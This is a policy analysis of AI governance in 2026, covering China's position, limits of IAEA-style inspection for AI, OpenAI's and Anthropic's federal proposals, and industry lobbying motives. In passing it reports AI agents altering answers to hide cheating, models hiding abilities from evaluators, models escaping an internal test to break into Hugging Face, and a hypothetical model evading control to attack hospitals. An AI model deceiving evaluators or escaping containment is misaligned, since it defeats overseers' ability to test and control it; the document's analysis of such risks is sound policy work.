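China has supported international AI governance in principle for several years. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 backed discussions within the UN about an institution to govern AI. In September 2026 its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that countries should improve their regulation, prepare for emergencies and cooperate across borders. He also wanted them to give development and security equal weight.

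China still did not sign an appeal asking UN members to explore such an institution. Fu's speech suggests some possible reasons. He warned against countries forming a technology "clique" and forcing others to take sides, and he attacked unnamed powers that sought "digital hegemony", according to ABC News' *For the sake of humanity, please control the AI technology we created* (2026). Most signatories are European countries or close American partners. The appeal also calls for verification, while the 2023 initiative did not commit China to accept outside inspectors.

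In September 2026 China also published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a series of guidance documents that began in 2024. Version 2.0, from 2025, already covered the loss of human control over AI and the misuse of AI to develop biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. These are largely the dangers that Amodei described to the Council. Chinese and Western experts could therefore probably agree on a list of risks. That would be a useful start, but they would still need common tests and a reason to believe each other's results.

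China's support for open-source models would complicate any agreement. Fu urged countries to promote models that anyone can download and run. Such models spread access to AI, and Hugging Face could use a Chinese one in an emergency. But a developer cannot recall a downloaded model or monitor what people do with it. Testing before release would matter more for these models than for closed ones, because no emergency order could be enforced on every copy.

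The Tribune concludes that Beijing gets to sound responsible "while conceding nothing on capability", which is fair so far. China gives up little by supporting a UN institution while the United States refuses to join one, so China's statements are weak evidence of what it would accept in a negotiation.

### The comparison with nuclear inspections

Supporters of a global AI body often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries do not divert material to weapons. The Tribune describes it as the model behind the September appeal, though the appeal does not name it. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told the Security Council that the world must regulate AI as it once regulated the atom. In 2023, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues proposed a body like the IAEA that could inspect AI systems and require audits,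 which is more than Altman later asked the Council for.

Nuclear inspectors can do much of their work by accounting. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships out 15 kg. It should have 105 kg left. If inspectors measure 104.9 kg, the missing 0.1 kg is probably measurement error. If they measure 95 kg, the missing 10 kg is more than the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

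AI has a partial equivalent in advanced chips, which a few companies make and which inspectors could track by serial number. A large training run is also hard to hide. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of its capacity, performs 4 × 10^14. Reaching the common legal threshold of 10^26 operations would take

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes.

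| What inspectors could measure | What it would tell them | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of advanced chips | Who could train a large model | Smuggled chips, and what the known chips are doing |
| A data centre's electricity use | Where large-scale computing takes place | Whether it is training a model or serving customers |
| Training records | How much computation went into a model | Falsified records, and strong models below the threshold |
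| Results of safety tests | Whether a model showed a dangerous ability | Abilities that the testers did not bring out or the model hid |
| Security around model weights | How easily someone could steal them | Copies that have already left |

The accounting does not work for the models themselves, because inspectors could count every chip in the world correctly and still not know who had a model. Stealing plutonium reduces the stock that inspectors measure, but copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place. The copy fits on a few hard drives and gives off no radiation.

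Inspectors would also have to lower the thresholds repeatedly, and watch many more sites each time, because the computation needed for a given ability falls as methods improve. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, by contrast, depends mostly on physics. If better methods cut the computation to a third each year, a model that needed 32,000 chips would need about 3,600 two years later. Those chips would draw about 5 megawatts and could be hidden in an ordinary data centre.

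Testing models directly would avoid relying on computation, but testing gives a less certain result than weighing plutonium. A weak result may mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers prompted it poorly. Unlike plutonium, a model may also behave differently when inspected. Bengio told the Council that AI agents had already altered their answers to hide cheating.

In 2024, scientists proposed an international body to make sure that states adopted model registration, disclosure and "tripwires", which are warning signs that trigger a response, according to Fortune (2024). A tripwire can be based on something a model is able to do, such as copy itself to another computer unaided, so it does not go out of date as training becomes cheaper. Evaluators would still have to detect the ability in time.

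Nuclear and AI inspection differ even more in their politics than in what they measure. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accept full inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers do not have to. An AI body would mainly need to inspect two of those exempt powers, the United States and China, where most frontier developers are. Both could also veto any penalty if the body referred serious violations to the Security Council, as the IAEA does.

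Arms control between rivals may be a closer comparison. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors worked for years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Both governments accepted this because each wanted to watch the other. Evaluators inside AI companies could do similar monitoring, though they would need to see much more than the products the companies release.

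The nuclear comparison works best for incident reporting. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by late September governments had adopted a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. Governments can evidently agree quickly on reporting rules after a bad enough accident. But Swedish instruments had detected Chernobyl's radiation before the Soviet Union admitted the accident, so it could not be kept secret. An AI incident may leave no such trace. After a recent cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham could say only that its speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools. An international reporting system for AI would therefore depend much more on developers telling the truth, unless independent evaluators were already working inside their companies.

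## What OpenAI and Anthropic have asked Congress to enact

OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed proposals for a federal law on frontier models within eight days of each other in June 2026. Both companies want Congress to require outside evaluation of the most capable models, but they disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a model and when federal law should displace state law. Anthropic later turned its proposal into a draft bill, which leaked in October and angered many AI safety advocates.

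### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on 2 June, two days before Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act. In an approach it calls "reverse federalism", the company argues that states have already tested rules for frontier models and that the California, New York and Illinois laws agree on the main ones, so Congress should adopt those nationally and then add to them.

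Developers would have to test their models for severe risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and progress towards recursive self-improvement. They would also have to publish safety frameworks and protect their model weights. Each large developer would hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. Employees who raised safety concerns would have legal protection, and companies would stay liable for severe harm, with no "blanket safe harbors". Most of this is already in the Illinois law, so OpenAI would largely be accepting nationwide the rules it will have to follow in Illinois by 2028.

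OpenAI's proposal would require companies to report incidents "involving deployed models". On a literal reading, OpenAI would not have had to report the most serious incident of the summer, in which models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face in July. The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty also covers models that a company uses only internally.

Once the federal law is in place, OpenAI wants Congress to preempt state laws "that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". States could still legislate on young people's safety, electricity, the environment and AI education. This ceiling preemption is broader than the FRONTIER Act's. A state law requiring developers to be able to shut a model down would probably survive the Act, since shutdown is not among the three subjects on which the Act preempts state law. OpenAI's wording would preempt such a law because it addresses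 the same risks.

### A federal evaluator that cannot block a release

OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI the main federal body for frontier AI, establish it permanently in law, fund it, and let it hire quickly at competitive pay. Its director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet official. CAISI would have access to classified computers and to experts from the national security agencies. It would also certify private assessors and write standards for them.

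Once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

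An evaluation like this could still influence a developer. Ignoring a published warning would badly weaken its defence in a negligence suit if the model later hurt people. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier models that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, so a developer that released a model without one could lose government customers. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a company under pressure from rivals may accept the risk of being sued and of losing those customers.

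The deadline makes the system depend heavily on CAISI's budget. Suppose five developers each release a model every two months, and all 30 models a year need evaluation. If a CAISI team takes a month to evaluate each model, two teams can evaluate 24 a year, and the other six are released without evaluation. With only one team, 18 are released without evaluation. A Congress or president who disliked the evaluations could prevent most of them by cutting the budget, without changing the law.

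OpenAI also proposes that the private organisations that CAISI certifies periodically assess models in internal use, security, and progress towards recursive self-improvement. These assessments would cover dangers that a check before release would miss. The assessors could not stop a model either, but they would send their findings to CAISI, which would use them to advise policymakers.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found that much of what the blueprint needs in order to work is missing. Researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and there are no certified assessors. OpenAI does not define "severe risk", although the duties on evaluation, whistleblowing and liability all depend on the term. Definitions like this can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was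 still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

The institute worries mainly that Congress can displace state law on the day a bill takes effect, while building a capable evaluator takes years, so for a time neither level of government might be able to do the job. OpenAI partly addresses this by saying that preemption should come with a comprehensive federal framework "in place", but it doesn't say whether "in place" means enacted or working. If Congress enacted the whole plan in March 2027 and CAISI needed two years to prepare, state laws could lapse in 2027 and compulsory evaluations wouldn't begin until 2029. Congress could avoid the gap by delaying preemption until CAISI was ready.

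The institute also questions the plan to build a new industry of private assessors. With only about five frontier developers to assess, government staff might be faster and more independent.

### Anthropic's June framework

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either have annual AI revenue above $500 million or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

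The word "or" in Anthropic's proposal closes a loophole in the FRONTIER Act. Alder, the hypothetical research company with rich backers and almost no sales, spends about $2 billion a year. The Act would not require it to have a safety framework or an auditor, but Anthropic's rules would cover it in full. Based on CSIS's count in May, the lower compute threshold could also cover up to six times as many models, though some of their developers might be too small to meet the financial test.

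Developers would test for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up any of those. At least every six months, they would publish a report on how much risk remained after their safeguards. Anthropic would allow redactions only if someone reading the public version could reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who had seen everything. The FRONTIER Act lists acceptable reasons for redaction but has no such test. Anthropic is more lenient on incident reports, allowing 15 days where the Act allows 72 hours.

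Within six months of enactment, each developer would also need an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the full risk report, have access to the company's most capable models, and publish a review that included any disagreements. The company could protect confidential information but could not otherwise control what the evaluator published.

Anthropic recognises that companies would look for lenient evaluators. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and, in the most important cases, assign highly rated ones at random. An industry fund could pay them, so that no evaluator depended on a single developer for money. Anthropic also proposes that the government publish standards for evaluators and explore licensing them.

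### Anthropic's options for blocking a model

The framework calls for some way to "block or deter" the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. Anthropic offers Congress a set of options instead of recommending one. A government agency could act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
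- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer or evaluator found that a model in use poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could seek limits on models already in use. Congress could let the agency impose these measures itself or require it to go to court. Congress could also bar the agency from relying on its own view of a model's risk, so that officials could act only in the four situations.

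Under the strongest combination of these choices, an agency could stop a developer's next release because an evaluator had not had enough time with the last model. Under the weakest, it would have to sue and wait for a judge to rule. The Institute for Security and Technology compares Anthropic's approach to aviation regulation, in which the government can block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests, but the comparison fits only the stronger combinations.

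In its framework, Anthropic asks Congress not to preempt state law unless the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, federal law should displace only state rules on the functions it takes over, such as testing for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators. Courts should resolve doubtful cases in the states' favour, and obeying the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law.

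This is a much higher bar than OpenAI's, but it is not entirely clear, because Anthropic lists the powers to block a model as possible approaches, not recommendations. A company could therefore argue that a law without those powers still includes every measure the framework proposed.

### The October draft bill

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill set out the proposals in the June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Much of the bill does match the framework. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists duties to test models, publish safety plans, report major incidents to the Commerce Department and protect whistleblowers, all of which were in the framework.

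The largest changes concern evaluators, blocking and state law. Evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department. They could certify themselves, and the department could not set standards for them, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). Developers could pay evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, but could still hire a more lenient evaluator the following year.

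A court could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., for an order, and no other federal agency or official could suspend the model.

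| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing evaluators | Government standards, with licences, ratings and random assignment as options | Registration and self-certification |
| Grounds for blocking | Missing reports, a poor evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | An imminent risk above the thresholds, from one of three causes |
| Who can block | An agency or a court, as Congress chooses | A federal judge |
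| Evaluator's finding of danger | Enough for the agency to act | The judge owes it no deference |
| Updating the rules | Annual agency review of coverage, and possibly wider rulemaking | Congress would have to set any new standard for evaluators or safe models |
| State law | Displaced narrowly, and only by a strong federal law | No state rules on disclosure, evaluation or incident reporting, and no state suspension of models for catastrophic risk |

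The draft is weaker because it drops most of the grounds for acting and gives the judge no reason to rely on the evaluator. Requiring court action does not in itself weaken it, since going to court was already one of the June options. The draft is stronger in letting a court halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model as well as its public release, and in requiring developers to report a model that broke out of containment and got into outside systems. Hashim also says the draft has good rules on company security.

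Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, argued that the draft fails Anthropic's own test for preemption. The newsletter thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him as saying that the draft is weaker than the framework, and weaker than existing state laws on points such as reporting deadlines and the kinds of risk covered. Bores is right about the test, even allowing for the vague wording on blocking, because the framework firmly recommended standards for evaluators and the draft leaves them out.

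### An imminent risk on day one

Suppose an evaluator at Cedar, the hypothetical very large developer, concludes on 1 March that a Cedar model already in public use is likely to evade control soon and attack hospital computers, which could kill hundreds of people. What happens next depends on which of the four texts is law.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, a certified assessor would send the finding to CAISI, with no emergency deadline. CAISI could recommend safeguards and alert the security agencies, but only Cedar could decide to withdraw the model. An official who wanted to force a withdrawal would need authority from another law. CNA reports that Washington made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, so the government can evidently compel a suspension, but the blueprint contains no procedure for doing so.

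Under Anthropic's June framework, the evaluator would publish its concerns in its review, again with no emergency deadline. The finding itself would give the agency grounds to act. If Congress chose the stronger options, the agency could restrict the model at once, and the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. If Congress chose the weaker ones, the agency would have to sue and ask for a quick hearing.

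CNA reports that the October draft would require the evaluator to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. An evaluator that saw the danger on 1 March but finished its assessment on 15 March would therefore have until 18 March. The department would then have to make its own case to the judge. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, says the department would have to show, among other things, that no alternative to a suspension would prevent the catastrophe. The judge would also have to consider how the suspension would hurt Cedar, its users and the public. Neither CNA nor Hashim mentions a deadline for the ruling.

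The House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would be the fastest. Cedar's IVO could alert the commerce secretary the same day, who could immediately issue a provisional order without finishing a technical assessment. The order would take effect when Cedar received it. A lawsuit would not automatically suspend a final order, and a judge could overturn one only if, for example, it was arbitrary or unlawful.

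| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's October draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator must tell | CAISI | The public, in its review | Commerce Department | Secretary of Commerce |
| Deadline | None | None for emergencies | 72 hours after completing the assessment | 72 hours after identifying the risk |
| Who can stop the model | Cedar | Cedar, or an agency or court | Cedar, or a federal judge | Cedar, or the Secretary |
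| Earliest compulsory stop | Never | Within days, under the strongest options | When the judge rules | 1 March |
| Proof needed | Not applicable | The evaluator's finding | Proof to a judge who defers to nobody | A preliminary determination, then adequate evidence at any hearing |

The FRONTIER Act uses the same thresholds as Anthropic's draft, 50 people and $1 billion, so a cyberattack likely to cause $900 million in damage and seriously injure 40 people would fall short under both. But the Act covers more causes of harm. The Secretary could stop a model that was about to help someone release a nerve agent, while a judge under Anthropic's draft could not, because chemical weapons are not on the draft's list.

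The more important difference is that the FRONTIER Act stops a model before the dispute over it is resolved, while Anthropic's draft lets the model keep running unless the government wins the dispute.

Suspending a model before a hearing is expensive if the government turns out to be wrong. If the model brought in a quarter of Cedar's revenue, a provisional order lasting the full 45 days would cost the company about $410 million. But if there was even a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster, the expected loss would be $1 billion, more than twice what the suspension would cost Cedar. For the very large harms that Anthropic itself warns about, it is better to suspend the model quickly and hold the hearing afterwards.

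### What the critics said

Calvin wrote that the draft made him "viscerally angry". He believes it would leave the public less protected than it is now, because state legislatures and courts would lose the power to suspend a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that eight states have sued OpenAI and want a ban on further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist. A state court probably could not grant such a request under the draft. Anthropic would preserve liability under state common law, but damages come only after an injury that a suspension might have prevented.

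Calvin also complained that the judge must weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it running. This complaint is less convincing, because a judge would reach that stage only after finding an imminent danger to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage, and would be unlikely to overlook it. Still, a law that lists only the harm of blocking a model could lead a cautious judge to give that harm extra weight.

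Hashim, writing in the AI policy publication Transformer, called the draft "much weaker" than the FRONTIER Act and objected to its rigidity. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never define what counts as a safe model and the states could not fill the gap, so stronger rules would need a new act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law displacing state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time. The draft's rigidity is probably the most damaging criticism, since Anthropic expects AI to advance very quickly. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, recently said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027.

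Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more favorable, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and crediting Anthropic with proposing more than other frontier developers had. He liked that evaluators would work with a company continuously and have better access to information than under the FRONTIER Act, but he thought the access rules might conflict with constitutional limits on government searches.

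Bullock also offered the best defence of the draft's weak points, which is that the powers it cuts back most, rulemaking and emergency shutdown, are those a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse. The June suspension gave Anthropic reason to worry about this. But Congress could address the risk by adding quick, independent court review to a system that stops the model first. Distrust of the president is a poor reason to let evaluators certify themselves. Bullock himself called government licensing the "bare minimum" and warned that, without it, auditors would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

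Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, argued that the thresholds are too high because the attack on Hugging Face caused neither $1 billion in damage nor 50 deaths. Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident has done harm on that scale. But the thresholds apply to the risk a model poses, not the damage it has already done. Anthropic's separate rule on containment would also have required a report of the attack. A court could have halted the models only if the government had shown that something far worse was imminent.

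### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the criticism within days. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told lawmakers it would rewrite its wording on preemption, which it called "not precise enough." In his full statement, which thezvi reproduces, Cimino said the new version would make clearer that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He described the draft as a partial translation of the June framework that left out some of what Anthropic would like in law.

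Cimino defended the principle of preemption by pointing to nuclear power and high-risk medical devices, where federal law also overrides some state rules. Both examples count against the draft because they involve federal approval in advance. A company needs a federal licence to run a nuclear reactor, and the Food and Drug Administration must approve a high-risk device before anyone can sell it. The draft would not give the Commerce Department the power to block AI models in advance.

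He also argued, more practically, that a bill with no preemption might not pass, because some members of Congress will not vote for an AI law unless it limits regulation somewhere. That was a fair assessment of the Republican Congress then in office, but the argument will matter less in the House from January.

Cimino promised to discuss the blocking power but did not promise to rewrite it. He compared the draft's procedure to the one for urgent workplace dangers, and agreed that the standard of proof must not be "so high that the power never gets used". Under the workplace safety law, officials can get a temporary court order before the employer has been heard. A similar rule for AI would address much of the complaint about speed while leaving the decision to a judge.

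Cimino also said that the bill would not replace the government's other national security powers. That conflicts with the reported ban on suspension by any other federal body, unless the ban covers only suspensions for catastrophic risk, as the FRONTIER Act's equivalent does. Stating that limit in the revision would be useful. Cimino added that it was "probably time" to reconsider the thresholds, and that Anthropic was working on stricter incident reporting, requirements for evaluators and ways to stop companies from seeking out lenient ones.

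Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised text by early December. Baker Botts still described the bill as an early, private draft on 5 November. According to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan outlined a plan for a federal floor on 19 November. Her plan would settle most of the dispute over Anthropic's wording in the states' favour and rule out the single national framework that OpenAI wants.

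## Why developers lobby for federal rules: theory, money and conduct

OpenAI and Anthropic are both asking Congress for rules that would cost them money. They may sincerely want the rules, but they may also expect state laws to cost them more. Legal scholars developed the second explanation long before frontier AI models existed, mostly from the history of environmental law.

### Why an industry might want a federal law

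In 1985 Elliott, Ackerman and Millian argued that inconsistent state regulation can lead an industry to lobby for uniform federal rules. Their evidence was the first major federal air pollution laws. Carmakers and soft coal producers faced the threat of state laws that differed and kept getting stricter, so they asked Congress for a national standard that would displace those laws.

DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, called this "defensive preemption" and found the same pattern in climate policy. State climate laws had pushed industry to seek a federal ceiling but left environmentalists unsatisfied, so both sides were appealing to Congress. DeShazo and Freeman thought a federal cap-and-trade scheme for greenhouse gases was likely to follow soon. The House passed one in 2009, but the Senate did not pass it. AI policy was in roughly the same position in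 December 2026, with both sides wanting Congress to act but favoring different laws.

A company's preferences can change as more states legislate. In an invented example, each state frontier law costs Cedar, the hypothetical very large developer from earlier sections, $20 million a year, and a federal law would cost $60 million. Under a federal floor, Cedar would still have to follow the state laws, but half of that work would overlap with the federal work, so each state law would add $10 million.

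| States with a frontier law | No federal law | Federal ceiling | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $60 million | $60 million |
| 1 | $20 million | $60 million | $70 million |
| 4 | $80 million | $60 million | $100 million |
| 8 | $160 million | $60 million | $140 million |

Cedar wants Congress to do nothing if there are no state laws. Once four states have passed laws, a federal ceiling saves Cedar $20 million a year compared with having no federal law, while a federal floor costs it an extra $20 million a year. Cedar would therefore lobby for a federal bill that sets a ceiling, but oppose the bill if Congress changed the ceiling to a floor. It would prefer a floor to the state laws alone only if more than six states had passed laws.

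The ceiling would save Cedar $200 million over ten years, so lobbying for it would be a good investment. A year of lobbying at $6 million, about OpenAI's rate in the third quarter of 2026, would pay for itself if it raised the chance of getting the ceiling by about 3 percentage points.

Not everyone thinks industry was behind the environmental laws. Johnston (2014) argued in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* that older, heavily developed states gained from them, because federal minimum standards for air quality put the same burden on less developed states that were competing for business. This explanation fits AI poorly. A factory could escape a state's pollution rules by moving, but a developer that left California would still have to follow SB 53 if it did business there.

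### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interest at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation, partly because it can keep competitors out. A rule with a fixed cost of $60 million would take less than 0.5% of Cedar's annual revenue but 6% of Birch's, so Cedar might prefer that rule to no rule.

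David Sacks, who was President Trump's top AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that would sideline its competitors, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued much the same, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*. But the main bills exempt small companies from their most expensive duties, so they would give most small rivals an advantage, though they could hurt a rich newcomer.

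Talking about safety could help the large companies even without a law. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by the Los Angeles Times, PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes says the two companies are building a "moat" by presenting themselves as the safest choice for investors and chip suppliers. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave them a reason to talk about caution but little reason to want outside evaluators who might publish bad news.

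Capture is more plausible in the choice of evaluators. Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI who now works at the evaluation group Transluce, told the Associated Press that the companies were promising to write their own auditing rules and choose who would grade them, not asking for more oversight by the government agency equipped to do it. His criticism describes the September accord at the White House well, and Anthropic's October draft bill would let evaluators certify themselves. The criticism is unfair to OpenAI's June blueprint, which would make CAISI evaluations compulsory for the most capable models.

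### What each motive would predict

Avoiding state rules and capturing the regulator are both selfish motives. Developers could also be sincerely worried about their models, want competitors to bear the same costs, or fear officials who can restrict a model without a fixed procedure.

| Motive | Conduct to expect | Conduct that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding state rules | Asks for a federal law when states start to legislate, and insists on a ceiling | Supports strict state bills |
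| Capture | Seeks rules that burden rivals more, or that it can influence later | Accepts evaluators it cannot choose |
| Sincere concern | Supports strict rules from any government, and takes costly steps alone | Proposes weaker rules than those already in force |
| Binding competitors | Supports any rule that covers its rivals, but will not go far alone | Accepts large costs that rivals escape |
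| Fear of arbitrary officials | Wants fixed grounds for action and review by a court | Offers officials broad discretion |

A company can have several of these motives at once, and its staff may disagree. Some conduct also fits more than one motive. For example, a company could support a strict state bill out of sincere concern or to bind its competitors.

### OpenAI

OpenAI called for government licences in 2023, when no state had a law on frontier models, so a wish to avoid state rules cannot explain the proposal. Sincere concern about safety could explain it, as could an attempt at regulatory capture, since licensing is a classic way to keep competitors out.

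The company's position changed once states began to write bills. In August 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. In March 2025 it offered to work with the federal government in return for regulatory relief, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). The relief it wanted included preemption of state AI laws. By then Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and no state had passed a frontier law, but legislators across the country had introduced hundreds of AI bills. Elliott and his co-authors similarly describe the threat of state laws as enough to change the carmakers' position.

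In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as meeting the state's requirements if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. By June 2026 OpenAI was proposing "reverse federalism", under which Congress would adopt the main state rules nationally and override the states' own.

OpenAI offered more in return for preemption as the states acted. In March 2025 it offered voluntary cooperation. Fifteen months later, with California's law in force and New York's on the way, it offered compulsory audits and federal evaluations. The theory of defensive preemption predicts this. Cedar would accept a federal ceiling costing up to $20 million a year if it faced one state law, and up to $80 million a year if it faced four.

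OpenAI's complaints about inconsistency also fit the theory. *Cooperative Federalism and Climate Change*, a Center for Progressive Reform paper critical of preemption, observes that people almost always raise the patchwork argument against state rules that are tougher than federal law. OpenAI says the California, New York and Illinois laws agree on the main points, but it warned of "confusion" over the Massachusetts bill, which goes further than all three.

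Sincere concern may still be part of the explanation. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, which puts a company at a disadvantage if it acts alone. Its blueprint also goes beyond Illinois law by adding an evaluation before release. But both of its main proposals since 2025 have asked for preemption, once when the proposed federal rules were very light and again when they were much heavier. Its most consistent aim is probably to avoid stricter state rules.

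### Anthropic

Anthropic has been much friendlier to state bills. In August 2024 it told Newsom that the benefits of an amended SB 1047 probably outweighed the costs, but it did not fully endorse the bill. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the legislature's final vote, and in 2026 it supported the much stricter Massachusetts rule. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic would not have done these things if it mainly wanted to escape state regulation.

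These endorsements may have involved little sacrifice. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and Anthropic had already published one in 2023. The company may not even have been above the compute threshold, since the three models that CSIS counted above 10^26 operations in May 2026 came from OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic could have been supporting rules that covered its rivals first, but a company with that plan would not have proposed a lower threshold. A month later, Anthropic proposed a federal threshold of 10^25, which would cover many more models, very probably including its own.

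The October draft bill is harder to explain because it would have blocked the Massachusetts rule that Anthropic supported. Sincere concern alone does not account for this, unless Anthropic accepted preemption as necessary to get any national law, as its head of federal affairs suggested.

Anthropic wants to bind its competitors. Daily Sabah reported that in February 2026 Anthropic separated the safety commitments it would keep on its own from those it thought the whole industry should adopt but would not adopt alone. In June it proposed a global system for suspending frontier development, on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. This position is reasonable if Anthropic believes that slowing down alone would only give the lead to a less careful company. It also lets Anthropic avoid a burdensome promise for as long as anyone else refuses to make it.

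Anthropic also has good reason to fear arbitrary executive action. In March 2026 the Defense Department designated it a supply chain risk (Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*). In June the administration made it restrict its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The White House also reportedly asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 (Kommersant's *FT* (2026)). Gregory Allen, who runs the policy analysis firm Decision Tree Research, complains that even written policy comes as letters to one company rather than consistent rules for everyone (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026)).

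Anthropic's proposals changed in a way that fits this motive. The framework it published on 10 June, before the restrictions ended, included an option to let an agency block a model on its own authority. Under the October draft, only a federal judge could do so. Anthropic may also have made the change to win Republican votes, so the timing is only suggestive. Fear of the executive explains the draft's limits on federal power but not its limits on the states.

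### Meta, Google and the investors

Other companies have taken a harder line against state rules. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* lists Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as opponents of state AI regulation, all arguing that a patchwork of laws would make compliance difficult. Google asked the federal government in March 2025 to prevent a patchwork of state laws on frontier AI, and in 2026 it joined OpenAI in opposing the Massachusetts rule.

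Meta has targeted state legislatures directly by setting up two super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025) reported in *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that one of them, the American Technology Excellence Project, pledged "tens of millions" to state candidates who favour AI. Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that countering state regulation was one of its aims.

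The investors act mainly through a super PAC called Leading the Future. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Its mission includes opposing policies that "stifle innovation" and the people who support them, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Leading the Future (2025) says it wants a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework" but does not specify any safety duties the framework should contain. A related group, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal law that would preempt state laws.

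The cheapest outcome for Cedar is to have no state laws and no federal one, as in the top line of the cost table. The 2025 moratorium on state laws, which included no federal replacement, would have come close to that. Congress seriously discussed a ceiling with federal duties attached only after the moratorium failed. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says the companies "resoundingly" lost the fight to stop state regulation but that little else has changed, which she considers a good result for them.

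### What developers spend on lobbying

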